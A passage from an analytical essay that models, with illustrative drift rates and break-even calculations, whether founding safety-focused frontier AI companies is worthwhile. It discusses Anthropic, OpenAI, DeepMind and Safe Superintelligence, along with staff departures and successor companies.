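| What counts as drift | Falling to the ordinary standard of the industry | First loosening of the company's rule for holding back a model without adequate safeguards |
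| Company-years | About 30, from OpenAI's founding in 2015, Anthropic's in 2021 and DeepMind's sale in 2014 | 3.2, from the adoption of each rule to its first loosening |
| Events | None, since all three had better grades than the other six companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index | 3 |
| Yearly drift rate | Between 0 and about 0.12 | About 0.9, and at least 0.19 |

The whole range lies below the example's break-even rate of 0.14 on the lenient count and above it on the strict count. A supporter and a critic of these companies could therefore agree on every fact about them, and on the benefits and drawbacks of entry, and still reach opposite conclusions.

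The lenient count is too favorable to the companies. In most of those thirty years they had weak models and caution required little sacrifice, so we should expect them to have stayed cautious. The index also grades companies largely on their policies and publications, whereas much of *b* depends on what a company does with a dangerous model.

The strict count is too harsh, because a company can loosen one rule and still be much more careful than its rivals. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied to critics that the company does what its current policies require and that people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't. He accepted that its record looks "quite bad" if people judge it by promises they took to be permanent. He also admitted that he and other employees had shown poor judgement in making the early policy sound so firm.

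The rate is also unlikely to be constant. Suppose it is 0.05 a year for three years, while rivals are far behind, and then 0.3 a year for two years once they catch up. The chance of staying careful for all five years is 47%, just below break-even. Someone who had watched only the first three years would probably have estimated 78% and recommended entry.

In the model, a developer that drifts never recovers, which may be too pessimistic given OpenAI's pauses and new rules in 2026. If a drifted developer has about a one in ten chance each year of becoming careful again, then at a drift rate of 0.2, a developer that starts out careful has a 48% chance of being careful after five years, instead of 37%. Entry would still lose value, but only 0.07 points.

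Company insiders could in principle make better estimates, but their record is not encouraging. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market probability was about 0%, even though Anthropic's models had improved rapidly. A forecast by an employee who helped build a safety policy should probably carry less weight than the history of similar policies elsewhere.

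### Benefits and harms that drift does not undo

Some of the good things Carlsmith lists that Anthropic might do, such as showing the public how models misbehave, could come early enough to survive later drift. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, credits its safety policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own. He adds that California and New York then put the idea of such frameworks into law.

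To model this, suppose 1 of the 3 points of benefit arrives early and the company keeps it whatever happens. At a drift rate of 0.2, entry is now worth 1 + 0.37 × 2 − 1 − 0.63, or about +0.10, instead of −0.53. The break-even drift rate rises from 0.14 to 0.22. This is the strongest reply to the drift objection, and a founder can act on it by doing useful work early instead of saving the company's influence for a crisis.

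But some of the most valuable items on Carlsmith's list can only happen late. He wants Anthropic to switch to using AI for a great deal of alignment research "at the right time", and to raise the alarm at the right time if the danger calls for it. Both would require Anthropic to give up some commercial advantage when that advantage was greatest.

Acceleration comes early too, and a company can't undo it by being careful later. OpenAI is the best example. Dario Amodei and other safety-minded researchers there pushed to make GPT-3 as large as possible, partly to give a careful developer enough of a lead to take its time before releasing anything. OpenAI began selling access to the model in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had wanted. DeepMind moved more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. Amodei and several colleagues took their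 safety concerns with them when they left to found Anthropic, but rivals had already learned that bigger models worked.

Defenders of this work argue that somebody else would soon have done it, and that if everyone had waited, chips would have become cheap and plentiful and later progress might have been dangerously sudden. Both arguments make *c* smaller. But Google's leaders made language models an urgent priority only after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the competition would have started later without OpenAI. A founder can be certain that the company will cause the harm counted in *c*, but it may never deliver most of the benefit counted in *b*.

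### The developer that would otherwise have the place

Another reply is that critics should compare a drifted company with whoever would otherwise have had its engineers, customers and chips, rather than with a perfectly careful company. If another ordinary company would have had them, the drifted developer does no extra harm. With *d* at zero and a drift rate of 0.2, entry is worth +0.10.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used a similar comparison to defend dropping the promise to pause. He said that if others were going ahead anyway, Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Mowshowitz replied that reality "does not grade on a curve". If several companies are each building something dangerous, the danger remains even if they are all equally bad.

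Both have a point. Kaplan is right that the effect of entering depends on what would happen otherwise. But the number of frontier developers isn't fixed, and xAI joined them after Anthropic did. A new developer partly adds to its rivals and partly replaces them, because good engineers and the newest chips are scarce. Founders who assume they will only replace someone else leave most of *c* and *d* out of the calculation.

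A drifted company might also be better than an ordinary one because of the people its founders hired. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a rushed and careless AI company with only ten employees who take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and very little influence, and must make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. He thought they could still reduce the risk substantially by choosing safety measures that needed few resources and did not get in anyone's way. They could also collect evidence of danger and borrow methods from outside researchers. A company founded by safety-minded people would probably still have at least ten such employees after it drifted.

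Commenters were less hopeful. One, citing experience at Google, said there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone else's work harder, and guessed that the ten would get about 0.3% of the computing power. Another thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, and OpenAI had not kept that promise. A third worried that managers would stop sharing information with the ten, or stop hiring people like them. Shlegeris accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill. His argument is a reason to lower *d* somewhat, but a founder shouldn't count on the ten people to replace a careful company.

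### Copying in both directions

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that a company announce its good practices as well as follow them. Announcing them makes the company more likely to keep following them, earns it some credit, and encourages others to do the same.

Rivals can copy a retreat just as easily. OpenAI added a clause about careless rivals to its framework six months after Anthropic had added one, though this doesn't prove it was following Anthropic. Suppose copying adds half a point of early benefit, but rivals also copy the company if it drifts, which raises *d* by half a point. The break-even drift rate then rises only from 0.14 to 0.16. Copying helps the case for entry much more if the practice is easy to keep, because rivals then have little reason to drop it later.

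For expensive measures, AI Lab Watch suggests a conditional promise. A company would commit to the measure if it were assured that all other frontier developers would do the same, and would explain how they could provide that assurance. Such a promise should drift less, because a company never has to keep it alone. But it has no effect until everyone agrees, so the founders would be relying on their rivals for that part of *b*.

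### What staff can do by leaving

Employees who joined a company because it was careful can leave if it stops being careful. If its leaders expect this, they have a reason to keep their commitments, which lowers *r*. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and watch its shares lose their value. He also said he hoped to admit it and leave if joining turned out to be a mistake.

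But the largest threatened departure so far brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 and weakened the board that was meant to keep the company careful. Even without such a crisis, employees who doubt the warnings about AI can join less careful companies that pay more and attach fewer conditions, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out. A company therefore has to worry about losing employees by being too careful as well as by not being careful enough.

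Departures also change who remains. If the ten most worried people leave a company of a thousand, it loses only 1% of its staff but may lose most of its internal critics. This is why Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave companies with very few safety staff. In his experience, most of those who left had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. They were not mainly protesting, and most didn't criticise their employers afterwards. A commenter disagreed about OpenAI, counting about six people who had publicly attacked its attitude to risk as they left. Public criticism can warn outsiders, but it does little to restrain the company unless regulators, customers or remaining staff act on it.

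### Companies founded by people who left

Some of the people who leave start another company, often for the same reason they joined the last one. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not want to leave AI to Google. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders with AI. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two others the following month.

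Sutskever and his co-founders tried to remove the commercial pressure he had seen at OpenAI. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that the company would make a safe superintelligence its first product and "not do anything else up until then". He meant "safe" as in nuclear safety rather than content moderation.

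The company has kept to this so far. By late November 2026 it had gone 29 months without releasing a model, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). This should make its *c* smaller, since rivals don't have to respond to its products. If *c* is half a point instead of 1, the break-even drift rate rises from 0.14 to about 0.20. But it has published no safety research and given rivals no safeguards to copy, so it has given up the early benefits that would survive drift, and nearly all its value depends on its still being careful at the end.

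Safe Superintelligence (SSI) still needs money and chips. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform in July. Sutskever has also softened the original plan. FutureSearch notes that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even going straight for superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually. His reasons were that superintelligence might take a long time and people need to see powerful AI in use to prepare for it.

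Releasing a model so that people can prepare would be a sensible revision, but doing so because waiting had become too expensive would look more like drift. Outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was behind a release, because the company publishes so little about its work.

Each new company can look worth founding even when the series as a whole has a negative value. Suppose a company enters five years before the decisive steps and drifts after three. Some of its staff then leave to found a second company, which has two years in which it could drift. At a drift rate of 0.2, the second company has a 67% chance of staying careful, so founding it is worth +0.68 points. But the first company has already lost 2 points, 1 by entering and 1 by drifting, so the two together are worth −1.32. The people who leave are right to found the second company if the rate is 0.2, but they should stay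 out if what they saw at the first company persuades them that it is above 0.35.

Carlsmith, like Karnofsky, rejects the argument that AI companies should act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because some competitors will keep going whatever anyone else does. This is a good answer for reckless rivals, but not for people who leave one careful company to found the next. They reason much as the earlier founders did, so each group should ask what happens if everyone in its position founds a company.

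The best argument for a series of careful companies is that the world may need only one of them to succeed. If two companies each have an independent 37% chance of staying careful, there is a 60% chance that at least one does. That may be enough for safety research, which one company can do for everyone. But restraint in a race requires both companies to stay careful, and the chance of that is only 14%. In practice, a fierce race puts pressure on both companies at once, so they are more likely to drift together than these figures suggest. The second company is therefore poor protection against the failure of the first.
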